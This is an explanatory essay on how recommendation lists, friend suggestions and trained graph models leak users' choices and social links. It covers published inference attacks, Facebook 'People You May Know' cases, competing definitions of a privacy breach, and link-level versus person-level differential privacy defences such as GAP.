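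## What recommendations give away

An observer can sometimes infer the records behind a platform's recommendations, such as friend suggestions and "similar listeners" or "people also played" lists. Every user sees these recommendations, whereas the attacks on trained models need prediction scores or embeddings, which ordinary users rarely see.

### How a "people also played" list works

A service that matched tracks only by genre or tempo would reveal nothing about its listeners. Most services use collaborative filtering instead, which means recommending things based on what many people have chosen. The usual version gives every pair of items a score for how often the same people choose both. One common score, cosine similarity, is

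similarity = people who played both tracks / √(listeners of one × listeners of the other)

Like Snapchat's formula for videos, this one keeps very popular tracks from topping every list. In the first example, three of the four listeners play track 3. Two play track 2, and both of them also play track 3, so the similarity between the two tracks is 2/√6, or 0.82. Track 1 scores 0.58 and track 4 scores 0.41, so the list for track 3 would run 2, 1, 4, with track 1 included only because Ana played it.

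On a real service the list names no users and combines the choices of thousands or millions of people, so it looks harmless.

### Watching a list change

Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011), in *You Might Also Like*, showed that someone who already knows some of a person's choices, perhaps from public reviews or posts, can infer others by watching lists of related items over time. If another item suddenly climbs the lists for many of the known choices at once, the person has probably just chosen it.

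Suppose a colleague knows three songs that Ana plays. An obscure track has five listeners, and one day its public listener count goes up to six. Its similarity to all three songs rises on the same day:

| Song Ana is known to play | Listeners | Shared with the obscure track | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1, then 2 | 0.045 | 0.082 |
| Second | 400 | 2, then 3 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
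| Third | 900 | 1, then 2 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

If the new listener had played none of these songs, all three scores would have fallen by about 9%, because the track would have gained a listener without sharing any more listeners with the songs. The new listener has therefore almost certainly played all three. If Ana is one of 20 people who like all three songs and hadn't yet played the track, the chance that she is the new listener is about one in 20. If knowing a fourth song narrows the 20 down to two, the chance is one in two.

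The score rises this much because the track is obscure. If the track had 5,000 listeners and shared 20 of them with the first song, one more shared listener would raise the score by only 5%, instead of 83%.

Calandrino and colleagues tested the method on people whose choices they could check:

| Service | What the observer knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a site that asks personal questions (5 volunteers) | 15 answers each | A third of the hidden answers, with no errors |
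| LibraryThing, a book catalogue (3 users) | 200 books each | 6 guesses per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
| Last.fm (9 users) | 500 tracks each | For one user, 27 correct tracks at 51% accuracy, or 557 at 21% |
| Simulated recommender with Netflix ratings (10,000 users) | Half of each user's ratings | 4.5% of a month's ratings at 90% accuracy |

The samples on the real services were very small and consisted of users selected for being unusually active or having long histories. The Netflix simulation was larger but covered only users with at least 100 public ratings.

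The method detects what people did, so it doesn't depend on their tastes being predictable. On simulated Hunch users it got 74% of the answers right, compared with 34% for a program that guessed from Hunch's statistics. In the Netflix test, a standard predictor would have ranked the typical inferred film below the top 1,000 for that user. The method most exposes rare and uncharacteristic choices, which people may have the most reason to keep private.

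Amazon does not publish purchases, so the researchers could check an inferred purchase only by waiting to see whether the customer reviewed the item. In one case, a gay-themed film entered the recommendation lists for five items that a customer had already reviewed, and its sales rank jumped at about the same time. The program inferred that he had bought the film, and he reviewed it within a month. Such cases show that some inferences were correct, but not how many of the others were wrong.

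### Do size and delay protect people?

One person's plays are harder to detect among those of millions, especially if the service rarely updates its lists. Calandrino and colleagues largely accept this, and conclude that customers of larger sites are generally safer. Last.fm had over 30 million monthly users, and in six months the researchers saw only one update, which covered about four months and coincided with a change to the algorithm. They also ran the Netflix simulation on 10,000 users because inference on all 460,000 would have been difficult. With that many people rating a catalogue of fewer than 18,000 films, most pairs of films get dozens of ratings on the same day.

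A listener's privacy depends on how many people play the same track, not on how many use the service. Music catalogues are so large that even a big service can have a great many tracks with only five listeners each. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that close to half of the tracks in a set of Spotify users' playlists occur only once.

Delaying updates has the same weakness. Suppose the service updates its lists once a month, and each of Ana's three songs gains 20% more listeners in that time, none of whom play the obscure track. If Ana is still the track's only new listener, its similarity to the songs goes to 0.075, 0.056 and 0.025, still well above the earlier scores. The colleague can still infer that Ana played the track, but not on what date. To hide her, the service would have to wait until several other people had played the track, which could take a year.

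A service can protect privacy better by leaving out rare items. Last.fm tended not to publish lists for unpopular tracks. Calandrino and colleagues also suggest shorter lists, because a single purchase rarely changes the top few places. Listeners with unusual tastes would then get less help in finding music. Recommenders already leave out rare items to some extent, since *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also shows 80% of recommendations going to 10% of artists.

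Current systems would help an observer in some ways and hinder one in others. De Nadai and colleagues retrain Spotify's audiobook model every day, and a single listener is enough to add a link to its graph, both of which would help. However, the model's output is a personal selection on each user's home page, not a public list for each title, and daily retraining on random samples probably shifts the rankings for reasons unrelated to any listener.

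*Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes a coarser design at the streaming service Deezer, which has 18 million active users. Its Daily Mix feature starts from a large graph of similar artists, built partly by collaborative filtering. A program divides the graph into about 5,000 clusters, and each user gets five daily playlists drawn from clusters that suit them. One person's plays are unlikely to move an artist from one cluster to another. Neither company's paper tests for leakage, so these are only reasons to expect less of it.

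### Lists made for one person

A personal recommendation list is hidden from the public but reveals more about the person it is for. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) tests how well an observer can guess a user's traits from such a list. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the best results were 76% accuracy for gender, 47% for age in seven bands and 21% for occupation in 21 categories. About 72% of the people in that dataset are men, so always guessing "male" would be nearly as accurate for gender. On listening data from Last.fm, accuracy for gender was 65%.

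An observer may also be able to get recommendations based on someone else's choices. Some recommenders find the few users most similar to a customer and suggest what those users chose. Calandrino and colleagues describe an observer who knows about eight of Ana's choices and opens several fake accounts with exactly those choices. The users most similar to each fake account are the other fake accounts and Ana, so anything new in the suggestions must come from her. About eight choices are enough even with hundreds of thousands of users, and if the recommender updates slowly, the observer only has to wait longer. The attack requires a recommender that compares users directly and an observer who knows its settings.

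He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, survey attacks that test whether a recommender's training data included a particular user or a single interaction, such as one purchase. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack on systems that use both people's past choices and their traits in one algorithm. The attack compares the target's history with the recommendations the target received and with a reference set. The comparison matters because good recommendations are weak evidence on their own. They may suit someone simply because that person's tastes are common.

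### Suggesting friends without revealing links

Shared behaviour can also reveal who knows whom. In May 2026 Leng, Chen and colleagues published *When Behavioral Data Betray Users*, which presents a method for inferring hidden social ties from public ratings and reviews. On Yelp data from Louisiana and Pennsylvania, the method found about half of the true ties while wrongly linking 10% of unconnected pairs.

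If one pair in 500 were connected, as in the earlier network of 10,000 users, about 99% of the flagged pairs would be wrong. This error rate may not deter a criminal who impersonates people's friends in fraudulent messages, since a wrong guess wastes one message and the criminal can start with the most likely pairs. Leng and colleagues estimate a return of 109% on a campaign of 500 such attempts and 1,098% on one of 10,000. When they added random noise to the data before release, the smaller campaigns lost money.

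The problem is harder for friend suggestions because they use the links themselves. *Personalized Social Recommendations* (Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma, 2011) begins with someone who has only one friend. If a shop recommends to that person only what their friends buy, the recommendations reveal the friend's purchases.

The three researchers then asked how good suggestions can be if the service must protect links with differential privacy, which limits how much any one link can change the chance of each suggestion. The person who receives a suggestion already knows their own links, so the rule has to protect only other people's.

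Suppose Ana has three friends in a network of a million people, and the service suggests whoever shares the most friends with her, currently Ben, who shares two. The person it is least likely to suggest, a stranger called Finn, has a chance of at most about one in a million. Linking Finn to each of Ana's three friends would make him the best suggestion. But under differential privacy with epsilon set to 1, each new link can multiply his chance by at most 2.72, so all three can multiply it by at most about 20. The service could then suggest Finn at most about 20 times in a million, even though he is the best candidate in the network. It therefore has to give up either the privacy guarantee or good suggestions for people with as few friends as Ana.

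The general result is that for useful suggestions, epsilon must be at least roughly

ln(number of users) / (links needed to make a stranger the best suggestion)

For Ana this is 13.8/3, or 4.6, a very weak guarantee. If it took 14 links to make Finn the best suggestion, epsilon could be about 1. People with few friends are worst off, because a few links are enough to change whom the service should suggest. Unlike with public lists of tracks, a larger network makes the problem worse. With a billion people, it would take 21 links instead of 14 to allow the same epsilon.

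Machanavajjhala and colleagues calculated the limits for a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts. With epsilon at 1, suggestions for 95% of accounts would be less than 3% as useful as the best possible ones, whatever method the service used. With epsilon at 3, suggestions for 79% would still be less than 30% as useful. They point out that the least connected people usually have the most to gain from good suggestions.

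The result assumes that every link is sensitive and that the service uses only links, and it applies only to a guarantee that must hold in the worst case. A service could break that guarantee without revealing anything most users could interpret, since a suggested stranger might be connected to them through any of several friends.

### When Facebook's suggestions exposed people

Journalists have documented cases in which the person could easily tell what the suggestion meant. Most of these cases come from Kashmir Hill's reporting on Facebook's "People You May Know" feature for the news sites Fusion and Gizmodo.

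In the summer of 2015, a psychiatrist whom Hill called Lisa found that Facebook was suggesting her patients to one another. The patients included people with HIV and people who had attempted suicide, according to Sophos News (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook had most likely used phone contacts to connect the patients through her. Facebook would neither confirm nor deny this, and said it could not explain a suggestion without more information from the people involved.

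Gizmodo's *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* describes a woman called Leila, who had a Facebook account under her real identity. For sex work she used a different name, email address and phone number, and she had no account under that identity. Facebook still suggested her clients to her, according to The Independent's *Facebook might be putting sex workers at risk of stalkers*. A client who received a suggestion for her account would have learned her real name.

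Facebook also suggested an older woman in Ohio to Hill herself, although they had no Facebook friends in common, according to an extract on Slashdot. The woman had the same surname, Porter, as Hill's biological grandfather, who had abandoned Hill's father when he was a baby and whom Hill had never met.

These accounts come from the people affected, and Facebook has not disclosed how it made the suggestions. Chance might explain a familiar surname, since a service with so many users will produce some uncanny matches, but it is a poor explanation for several patients of the same psychiatrist, or for the clients of a woman who had taken care to keep her two identities apart. Facebook's size did not protect any of them, because a friend suggestion depends on the few people around one user, not on an average over millions.

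## When a correct guess counts as a leak

A correct guess is not always a breach of privacy, although researchers usually call an attack successful when its guesses are right. For example, anyone might guess that two people who share an office and a hobby are friends, even if their employer has leaked nothing. The three main definitions of a privacy breach differ on several cases that are common in networks.

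### Outcome, participation and context

Under one definition, a breach occurs when someone learns a private fact about a person. The usual measure compares an observer's beliefs before and after they see the data. In the earlier Bayes example, learning that four of a person's ten friends had a trait raised the probability that the person had it from 10% to 91%.

This definition is too broad. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that a before-and-after comparison treats anything learned from data as a violation, even general knowledge such as the fact that smoking causes cancer. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* gives a practical example. Guessing that people belong to the majority race or ethnicity of their census block is right 75% of the time for 98% of the population, and always right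 for 11%. The note argues that this is not an attack, because the Census Bureau intends its data to show each block's majority group.

The second definition counts a breach only to the extent that a result depends on the person's own record. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates this with a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so the finding harmed her but her participation did not. The finding may also help her, if it persuades her to stop smoking.

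Differential privacy turns this idea into a formula. Let K be a computation that includes some randomness, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S any set of possible outputs. Then K satisfies the guarantee if, for every such choice,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Suppose an insurer consults the study's database before deciding whether to cover Mary, and would refuse her with 10% probability if her record were missing. With epsilon (ε) at 0.1, the probability of refusal with her record included is at most about 11%. Any output that is impossible without her record must also be impossible with it.

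The third definition comes from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which argued that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. Her later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes each movement by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it moves. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness in confidence loses no privacy, but if the doctor tells the patient's employer, the change of recipient and terms makes it a breach. A breach can also involve information that was never secret. Shoppers can see into each other's trolleys, but a company that records everything one person buys is a different recipient.

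### Four hard cases

| Case | By outcome | By participation | By context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone guesses a non-user's sexual orientation from friends who are members | Breach if the guess is right | No breach, because he has no record | Breach |
| A model trained without a friendship predicts it | Breach if the prediction is right | No breach of that link | Depends on who receives the prediction |
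| A model trained on the same friendship confirms it | Breach | Breach if the link changed the model's answers | Depends on who receives the answers |
| A friend suggestion exposes a psychiatrist's patient | Breach | Breach if the suggestion relied on the patient's own data | Breach |

The non-user is the hardest case for the participation definition. Dwork models a database as rows that each hold one person's data, and the non-user has no row to add or remove. The outcome definition also works badly for him, since a wrong guess reveals no private fact but can still get him fired. The context definition fits better, because his friends gave the platform their contacts to find people they knew, and he never agreed to tell it his orientation. Nissenbaum discusses the MIT study of Facebook friendships, whose subjects, unlike him, had joined the site. She writes that people who accept that Facebook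 knows their friends may still be appalled that it knows their orientation.

In the example with two hidden friendships, an observer who pairs people with equal scores is right about both. But only the Ana–Ben link changed anyone's score, since Cat and Dan get the same scores with or without theirs. Judged by participation, only Ana and Ben suffered a breach. The observer cannot tell which friendship leaked, because they found both in the same way.

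If we judge leaks by context, who receives the information matters more than how it was inferred. Most users would expect the platform to suggest Dan to Cat because they have friends in common. But if a security contractor works out from the scores that Ana and Ben are friends, the information has reached someone neither of them had in mind.

Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016) describes how Facebook suggested several older and infirm strangers to a snowboarder in his thirties, who guessed that they saw the same psychiatrist. Another patient recognised a suggested person from the elevator at the psychiatrist's office and so learned that person's full name. Facebook had revealed names and faces, and the patients inferred the medical connection themselves. The psychiatrist could not confirm the snowboarder's guess without breaking her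 duty of confidentiality.

She had not shared her contacts with Facebook, but she had once given it her mobile number, so the reporter guessed that the match came from the patients' phone contacts. If that is right, and a patient would never have appeared in the suggestions without sharing those contacts, no value of epsilon would permit the suggestion. It would then count as a leak under the participation definition, as it does under the other two.

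### The argument that inference is not a leak

The participation definition clears the guess about the non-user on purpose. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) defend this position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They were responding to researchers who had predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with census data protected by differential privacy as with the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues thought this a serious mistake. Their argument, with a smoker called Mr S, runs as follows:

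1. Researchers learn a pattern from many people, such as that smokers are more likely to get cancer.
2. The pattern would be practically the same without any one person's record.
3. Someone who already knows that Mr S smokes applies the pattern to him and concludes that his risk is high.
4. That conclusion therefore comes from the pattern and the known fact, and reveals nothing from his medical record.

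If this were a violation, they add, science would be a privacy attack. They note that a voter who moves house or changes their name may get a different prediction, and take this as a sign that the prediction is about a statistical relationship, not the individual.

In a social network, the pattern is homophily, and by this argument learning it is not a leak. The rate at which friends share a religion, measured over millions of people, is the same with or without Ana. But guessing Ana's religion also requires the names and religions of her friends, which are in their records. In the Bayes example, deleting one of the four friends who have the trait lowers the probability from 91% to 63%. Unlike in the smoking study, a guess about one person in a network can thus depend heavily on a single record, but that record belongs to someone else. Deleting Ana's own record would change nothing if her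 friends' lists still named her. A row-by-row test would therefore find a leak about the friend but none about Ana.

Bun and colleagues could reply that the leak happened earlier, when the observer obtained the friend lists. Their argument takes it as given that someone knows Mr S smokes, and leaves open how they found out. This is a good answer when an outsider has copied the lists, but not when the platform makes the inference itself, since it holds the lists with its users' permission. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, also question the assumption that learning about one record from others is never a violation, and study how much such reasoning can disclose even when every answer satisfies the guarantee. (Correlation between linked people's records is a separate difficulty for the guarantee itself.)

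Nissenbaum rejects a looser argument that companies rely on. They claim a right to the data people give them in exchange for a service, treat it as property to buy and sell, and conclude that anything they infer from it compromises nobody's privacy. She replies that permission to hold one kind of information does not extend to another. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, that norm still applies when Facebook infers it from a friend list. She compares the companies' argument to defending a fertiliser bomb on the ground that its ingredients are harmless.

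Restrictions on a product can also justify restrictions on its ingredients. In 2011 the US government proposed making people register to buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser used in bombs. By the same reasoning, friend lists might deserve stricter rules because of what they reveal. The weakness of relying on norms is that someone has to establish what they are, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that there may be no settled norm for new kinds of data and new recipients.

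Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2021) locates the violation in the step that Bun and colleagues consider harmless, the move from a statistic about many people to a claim about one. He calls this step the "prediction gap". By his definition, someone violates a person's or group's predictive privacy by predicting sensitive information about them, against their will or without their knowledge, from data about many other people. This definition covers the non-user directly, and it applies even if the other people's data was anonymous.

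In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls predictive privacy and differential privacy antagonists, and suspects that industry promotes differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models viable. He is right that differential privacy does nothing to stop the predictions those businesses use. Dwork acknowledges that her guarantee does not protect people from harm that follows from a study's conclusions. But this limitation does not show why companies adopt differential privacy.

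Like the outcome definition, his definition covers too much. A doctor who uses other patients' records to estimate an unconscious patient's risk of a stroke is predicting sensitive information without the patient's knowledge. Few people would object to that, but people would object if an insurer secretly made the same prediction. The context definition accounts for this difference because the information goes to a different recipient.

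### How much a trained model adds

A high score in an attack shows that an observer guessed well, but they might have guessed as well without the company's model. He and colleagues therefore compared link stealing with ordinary link prediction. For traits, the equivalent baseline is imputation, which survey researchers have used since the 1970s to fill in missing values from known ones.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, made this comparison on ordinary tables. Earlier attacks on models did no better than imputation, and several often did worse than always guessing the most common answer. In one test, the observer tried to pick out Hispanic patients from Texas hospital records, and the researchers measured precision among the 100 likeliest candidates:

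| Similar records the observer already had | Imputation, no model | Black-box access to the model | Access to its inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model considerably helped observers who had almost no similar data, but was of little use to those who already had plenty. It mostly revealed the pattern in its training data. The risk was the same whether or not a person's records were in that data, and training with differential privacy did not reduce it. There was little breach if judged by the effect of participation, but the outcome was still that Hispanic patients in general became easier to identify. Jayaraman and Evans argue that this should count as a privacy risk, though a different one from the risk a person takes by contributing data.

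Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023), in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, made this comparison for GNNs. They took 100 people from a model's training data, hid one trait of each, and tried to recover it. One method fills each gap from the values of the person's neighbours, without using the model, and repeats this several times so that values spread through the graph. The other starts the same way, then submits the completed profiles to the model, keeps the value for the person about whom the model is most confident, and repeats until no gaps remain. Like membership inference, this second method relies on models being more confident about their training data.

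For yes-or-no traits, the observer did up to 4% better without the model when nobody's value for the sensitive trait was known. Even random guesses beat an attack that started from random values and then consulted the model. This suggests that the model's confidence was a poor guide in this attack, and a better attack might learn more from the same model.

When the observer already knew half of the sensitive values, the model did help the neighbour-based method. The researchers report a gain of 21% on the citation network Cora, but in their conclusion they attribute the same figure to the extra knowledge, so it is unclear how much came from the model. For numerical traits, the most accurate method on both networks tested used the model, but on the music site LastFM the neighbour-based method with the model was the least accurate of all. Their overall finding, that GNNs generally reveal no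 more than imputation does, therefore fits yes-or-no traits better than numerical ones.

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison directly. Song and Palanisamy classify the 2023 attacks as imputation, and argue that repeated queries cannot recover sensitive traits if a company removes them before training. Their own attack on Pokec used no model, so it shows how much can be inferred without one but doesn't measure what a model would add.

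A model's answers do help infer links. In Wu and colleagues' tests on friendships between LastFM users, the best ordinary link prediction had an AUC of 0.866, and adding the model's answers raised it to 0.930. One likely reason models help more with links than with hidden traits is that a person's other traits already reveal much about a hidden one, while a link between two dissimilar people may not show up in any data outside the graph. Zhou and colleagues found that leakage depends on how homophily interacts with the model's design, so a result for one network and one model may not hold for another.

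Even the LastFM gain does not show that any particular friendship leaked because it was in the training data, since a model also learns which sorts of people tend to be friends. To check whether a friendship leaked this way, researchers have to train a second model without that link and see whether the attack still works. In D'Angelo and colleagues' test on deleted citations, one attack still worked on a model trained without them.

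## Guarantees that hide a link and guarantees that hide a person

A company can make link stealing harder by rounding its model's scores or watching for suspicious queries, but neither step limits what a cleverer attack might recover. Differential privacy does set a limit. Dwork's version compares two datasets that differ in one person's row, but a graph has no such rows, so its owner must first decide what counts as one record.

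Research on graphs often loosens Dwork's formula slightly. Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *GAP*, apply it to a computation K on any two graphs, G and G′, that differ in one record, and add a small allowance for failure, delta (δ):

Pr[K(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(G′) ∈ S] + δ

They set delta below one divided by the number of records.

A link-level guarantee ("edge-level" in papers) treats one link as the record, so G′ is G with one link missing. A person-level guarantee ("node-level" in papers) treats one person as the record, so G′ is G without that person, their profile and all their links.

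### From one link to twenty

At the same epsilon, a guarantee that hides a link can protect a person much less than one that hides the person. Suppose a computation has a link-level epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0, and Ana has 20 links. Removing one of them changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. Removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to e^20, about 485 million, because the factors multiply. A result that had a one in 485 million chance without Ana's links could be almost certain with them. For someone with 144 links, the average on VK, the factor can reach e^144, a number with 63 digits.

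These are worst cases, and a particular computation may reveal much less. But to promise Ana an epsilon of 1 for all her links together, the company would need a link-level epsilon of 1/20.

A link-level guarantee also leaves profiles unprotected. Sajadmanesh and colleagues recommend it only when the data about each person is public or harmless. This fits Song and Palanisamy's result on Pokec, where hiding the links did little to stop their attack from inferring users' traits.

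### Flipping links at random

The simplest way to publish a whole graph under a link-level guarantee is to flip links at random. For each pair of people, the publisher reverses the record with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), deleting the link if there is one and adding one if there isn't. A linked pair then appears as linked with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and an unlinked pair with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The first probability is e^ε times the second, so the guarantee holds.

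In the earlier example of a network with 10,000 users and 100,000 links, the results are as follows:

| Epsilon | Pairs flipped | Real links kept | False links added | Share of published links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48.8% | 51,000 | 24.3 million | 0.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73,000 | 13.4 million | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 99,300 | 334,000 | 23% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 99,900 | 45,000 | 69% |

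At epsilon 1, Ana would keep about 15 of her 20 friends and gain nearly 2,700 strangers, so a graph neural network (GNN) that averaged over her neighbours would learn almost nothing from her friends. At epsilon 5, she would gain about 67 strangers. Protecting all 20 of her links would require an epsilon of 0.05, which is close to tossing a coin for every pair.

Some facts about the whole network can still be estimated. For example, anyone can correct the number of links for the known rate of flipping, and at epsilon 1 the result would typically fall within about 7,000 of the true 100,000. Publishing only the number of links, with random noise added, would be far more accurate, because one link changes that number by 1 and noise of about the same size is enough for an epsilon of 1.

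### Adding noise while the model combines neighbours

A company that only wants to train a model doesn't need to publish a graph. The GAP method of Sajadmanesh and colleagues hides links inside the model, in three stages:

1. A small network turns each person's profile into a short list of numbers, without using any links, and scales the list to a length of 1.
2. For each person, GAP adds up the neighbours' lists and adds random noise to every number in the total. It rescales the result and can repeat the process to reach neighbours further away.
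3. GAP stores the noisy totals and trains a classifier on them, without looking at the links again.

GAP treats links as one-way, so removing one takes a single list of length 1 out of one person's total. The noise has to hide only that change. With K rounds of adding up and noise of standard deviation σ, the link-level guarantee is

ε = K/(2σ²) + √(2K ln(1/δ)) / σ

With two rounds and a delta of one in a million, an epsilon of 4 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2. For lists of 16 numbers, as in the experiments, the noise is a random vector of length about 8. If Ana's 20 friends are alike, their lists can add up to a total of length up to 20, so what they have in common is still detectable. Someone with two friends has a total of length at most 2, which the noise hides. GAP therefore lost less accuracy on graphs where nodes had many links.

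The third stage matters because an ordinary GNN reads the graph again for every query, so private training alone would not protect the links. GAP answers from the stored totals, and additional queries about the same graph cause no further privacy loss.

The researchers tested GAP on three graphs. On the Facebook graph, the model predicts the class year of people at one US university. On the other two, it predicts the community a Reddit post belongs to and the category of an Amazon product.

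| Method | Epsilon | Facebook accuracy | Reddit accuracy | Amazon accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP without noise | No guarantee | 80.0% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| GAP, link-level | 4 | 76.3% | 98.7% | 83.8% |
| GNN on a randomly flipped graph, link-level | 4 | 50.4% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Model that ignores links | 0 for links | 50.8% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| GAP, person-level | 8 | 63.2% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
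| Model that ignores links, person-level | 8 | 50.2% | 81.5% | 73.6% |

On Facebook, hiding single links lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and hiding whole people lowered it by about 17. The GNN trained on a graph with flipped links did no better than a model that ignored friendships, even though its flipping method limits the number of false links. Only the Facebook nodes are people. On the other two graphs, the "person-level" guarantee protects a single post or product, and one author or buyer may be connected to many of them.

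An epsilon of 8 still allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of nearly 3,000, so the researchers also tried membership inference on the person-level models. On Facebook, the attack's AUC fell from 0.82 without noise to 0.53 at epsilon 16. A weak guarantee can therefore defeat a known attack, although Lassila and colleagues have since improved on this kind.

### Why hiding a person requires a cap

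Under a person-level guarantee, the noise must hide everything that one person can change. A newcomer to a network of 10,000 users could link to everyone, changing 10,000 totals by up to 1 each. The combined change has a length of √10,000, so the noise would have to be 100 times as large as the noise needed to hide a single link. If nobody could affect more than 100 others, 10 times as large would be enough.

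GAP's person-level proof covers graphs in which everyone's number of links stays under a cap. If some people have more, GAP randomly samples their neighbours. A low cap discards real links, but a high one requires more noise. On the Facebook graph, accuracy rose with the cap up to a point and then fell.

Enforcing a cap on links per person can itself reveal that someone is in the data. Suppose the cap is one, and a program goes through the chain Ana–Ben, Ben–Chloe, Chloe–Dev, Dev–Eva in that order, keeping each link unless either person already has a kept link. It keeps Ana–Ben and Chloe–Dev. If Ana had never joined, it would keep Ben–Chloe and Dev–Eva. Her presence changes every link the program keeps, including those between people who may not know her, and noise sized to hide one link would not hide that change.

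*Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to add up values attached to links without this problem. The method starts with the largest values. Removing one person may still completely change which links it keeps, but their total changes by at most the cap, whatever the graph. If the four links in the chain have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 1.6 with Ana and 1.4 without her.

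*Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, November 2026) uses this idea to train models on data such as emails, where each example belongs to two people. At every training step, each example produces a correction to the model's weights. The method spreads each correction over a longer list of numbers so that no single number is large, then computes separate capped sums of the positive and negative values and adds noise to them. The guarantee holds for every graph, including those where some people exceed the cap.

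An earlier method by Ganesh and colleagues hides the content of a person's messages but not whom they wrote to. For example, if a messaging company used it to train a model that predicts which users will talk to each other, the model could give higher scores to pairs who already do. This could reveal someone's contacts even if every message had the same text.

The stronger guarantee cost almost no accuracy in either of their tests, which classified comments on Wikipedia and Reddit. It cost a great deal of time:

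| Task | Users | Time with the earlier method | Time with the person-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a comment support a candidate for Wikipedia administrator? | 10,900 | 11 seconds | 4 minutes |
| What kind of comment is this Reddit post? | 54,000 | 9 minutes | 5 hours 18 minutes |

The best caps were low. On Wikipedia, where the most active user had 1,260 links, the model ranked comments best with a cap of 4. On Reddit the best cap was 1 or 2, partly because half of the users had only one link.

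This is the strongest person-level result so far for training on such data, but neither model was a GNN, and the larger one had only about 27,000 weights. The method cannot yet handle examples that belong to more than two people, such as group chats. The researchers also chose the caps and other settings using the data without privacy protection, so the guarantee covers each training run but not the choice of settings.

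Publishing an entire graph under a person-level guarantee is harder still. *SoK: Practical Aspects of Releasing Differentially Private Graphs* (2026) describes PrivCom, a method that publishes a graph with the same people as the original. It has to add many false links to make those people indistinguishable.

Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack*. They studied an attacker who links a new account to a target and watches whose scores change. Their guarantee hides the addition of one account with one link, because a full person-level guarantee would add more noise than is needed against this attacker. On average, their defences cut the attack's effectiveness by 71.9% and the model's usefulness by about 3.2%. But the guarantee does not cover the arrival or departure of a person with 20 links.

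### Six methods against an attack on the whole network

Fu and colleagues tested whether link-level guarantees stop topology inference, the attempt to rebuild a network from a model's answers. They trained GNNs with six published methods at epsilon 7 and attacked samples of 100 nodes in each of three ways. On the music network LastFM, the results were:

| Protection | Overlap with the real links (most successful attack) | Model accuracy |
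|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.8% |
| EdgeRand (random flipping) | 98.7% | 69.8% |
| LapEdge (noise added to the table of links) | 58.1% | 54.9% |
| LPGNet | 22.7% | 56.8% |
| Eclipse | 20.9% | 73.9% |
| PrivGraph | 19.2% | 46.9% |
| GAP | 16.5% | 67.6% |

They conclude that every method either left the network exposed or badly damaged the model. It is unsurprising that random flipping failed at this epsilon, since it reverses only about one pair in 1,100. A sample of 100 users has 4,950 pairs, so flipping would add four or five false links and leave nearly all the real ones. Across the whole LastFM network it would add about 26,000 false links to 55,600 real ones, which helps explain the loss of accuracy. A lower epsilon would hide more links but reduce accuracy further.

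The attacks did not violate the guarantee, because an epsilon of 7 allows the odds that two people are friends to rise by a factor of nearly 1,100. If one pair in 500 are friends, the probability for a given pair can rise from 0.2% to 69%.

Fu and colleagues propose a method, PGR, that trains the model on a replacement graph rather than the real one. PGR first trains an ordinary GNN on the real graph and records its predictions. It then builds a new graph of the same people, starting with no links and adding them one at a time. Each time, it chooses the pair that should most help a new model reproduce the recorded predictions, but never a pair that is linked in the real graph. The company releases the model trained on the new graph.

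The defence worked well in the tests. On Cora, the attack had recovered every link in the samples, but with the defence in place its overlap with the real links fell to about 1%. On the denser Emory social network, the overlap was still 9–13%, which the researchers consider close to guessing. They give the largest loss of accuracy as 0.1% in their introduction, but their detailed results include a loss of 0.87% on Emory. An attacker who knew how the defence worked gained at most 0.4 points of overlap.

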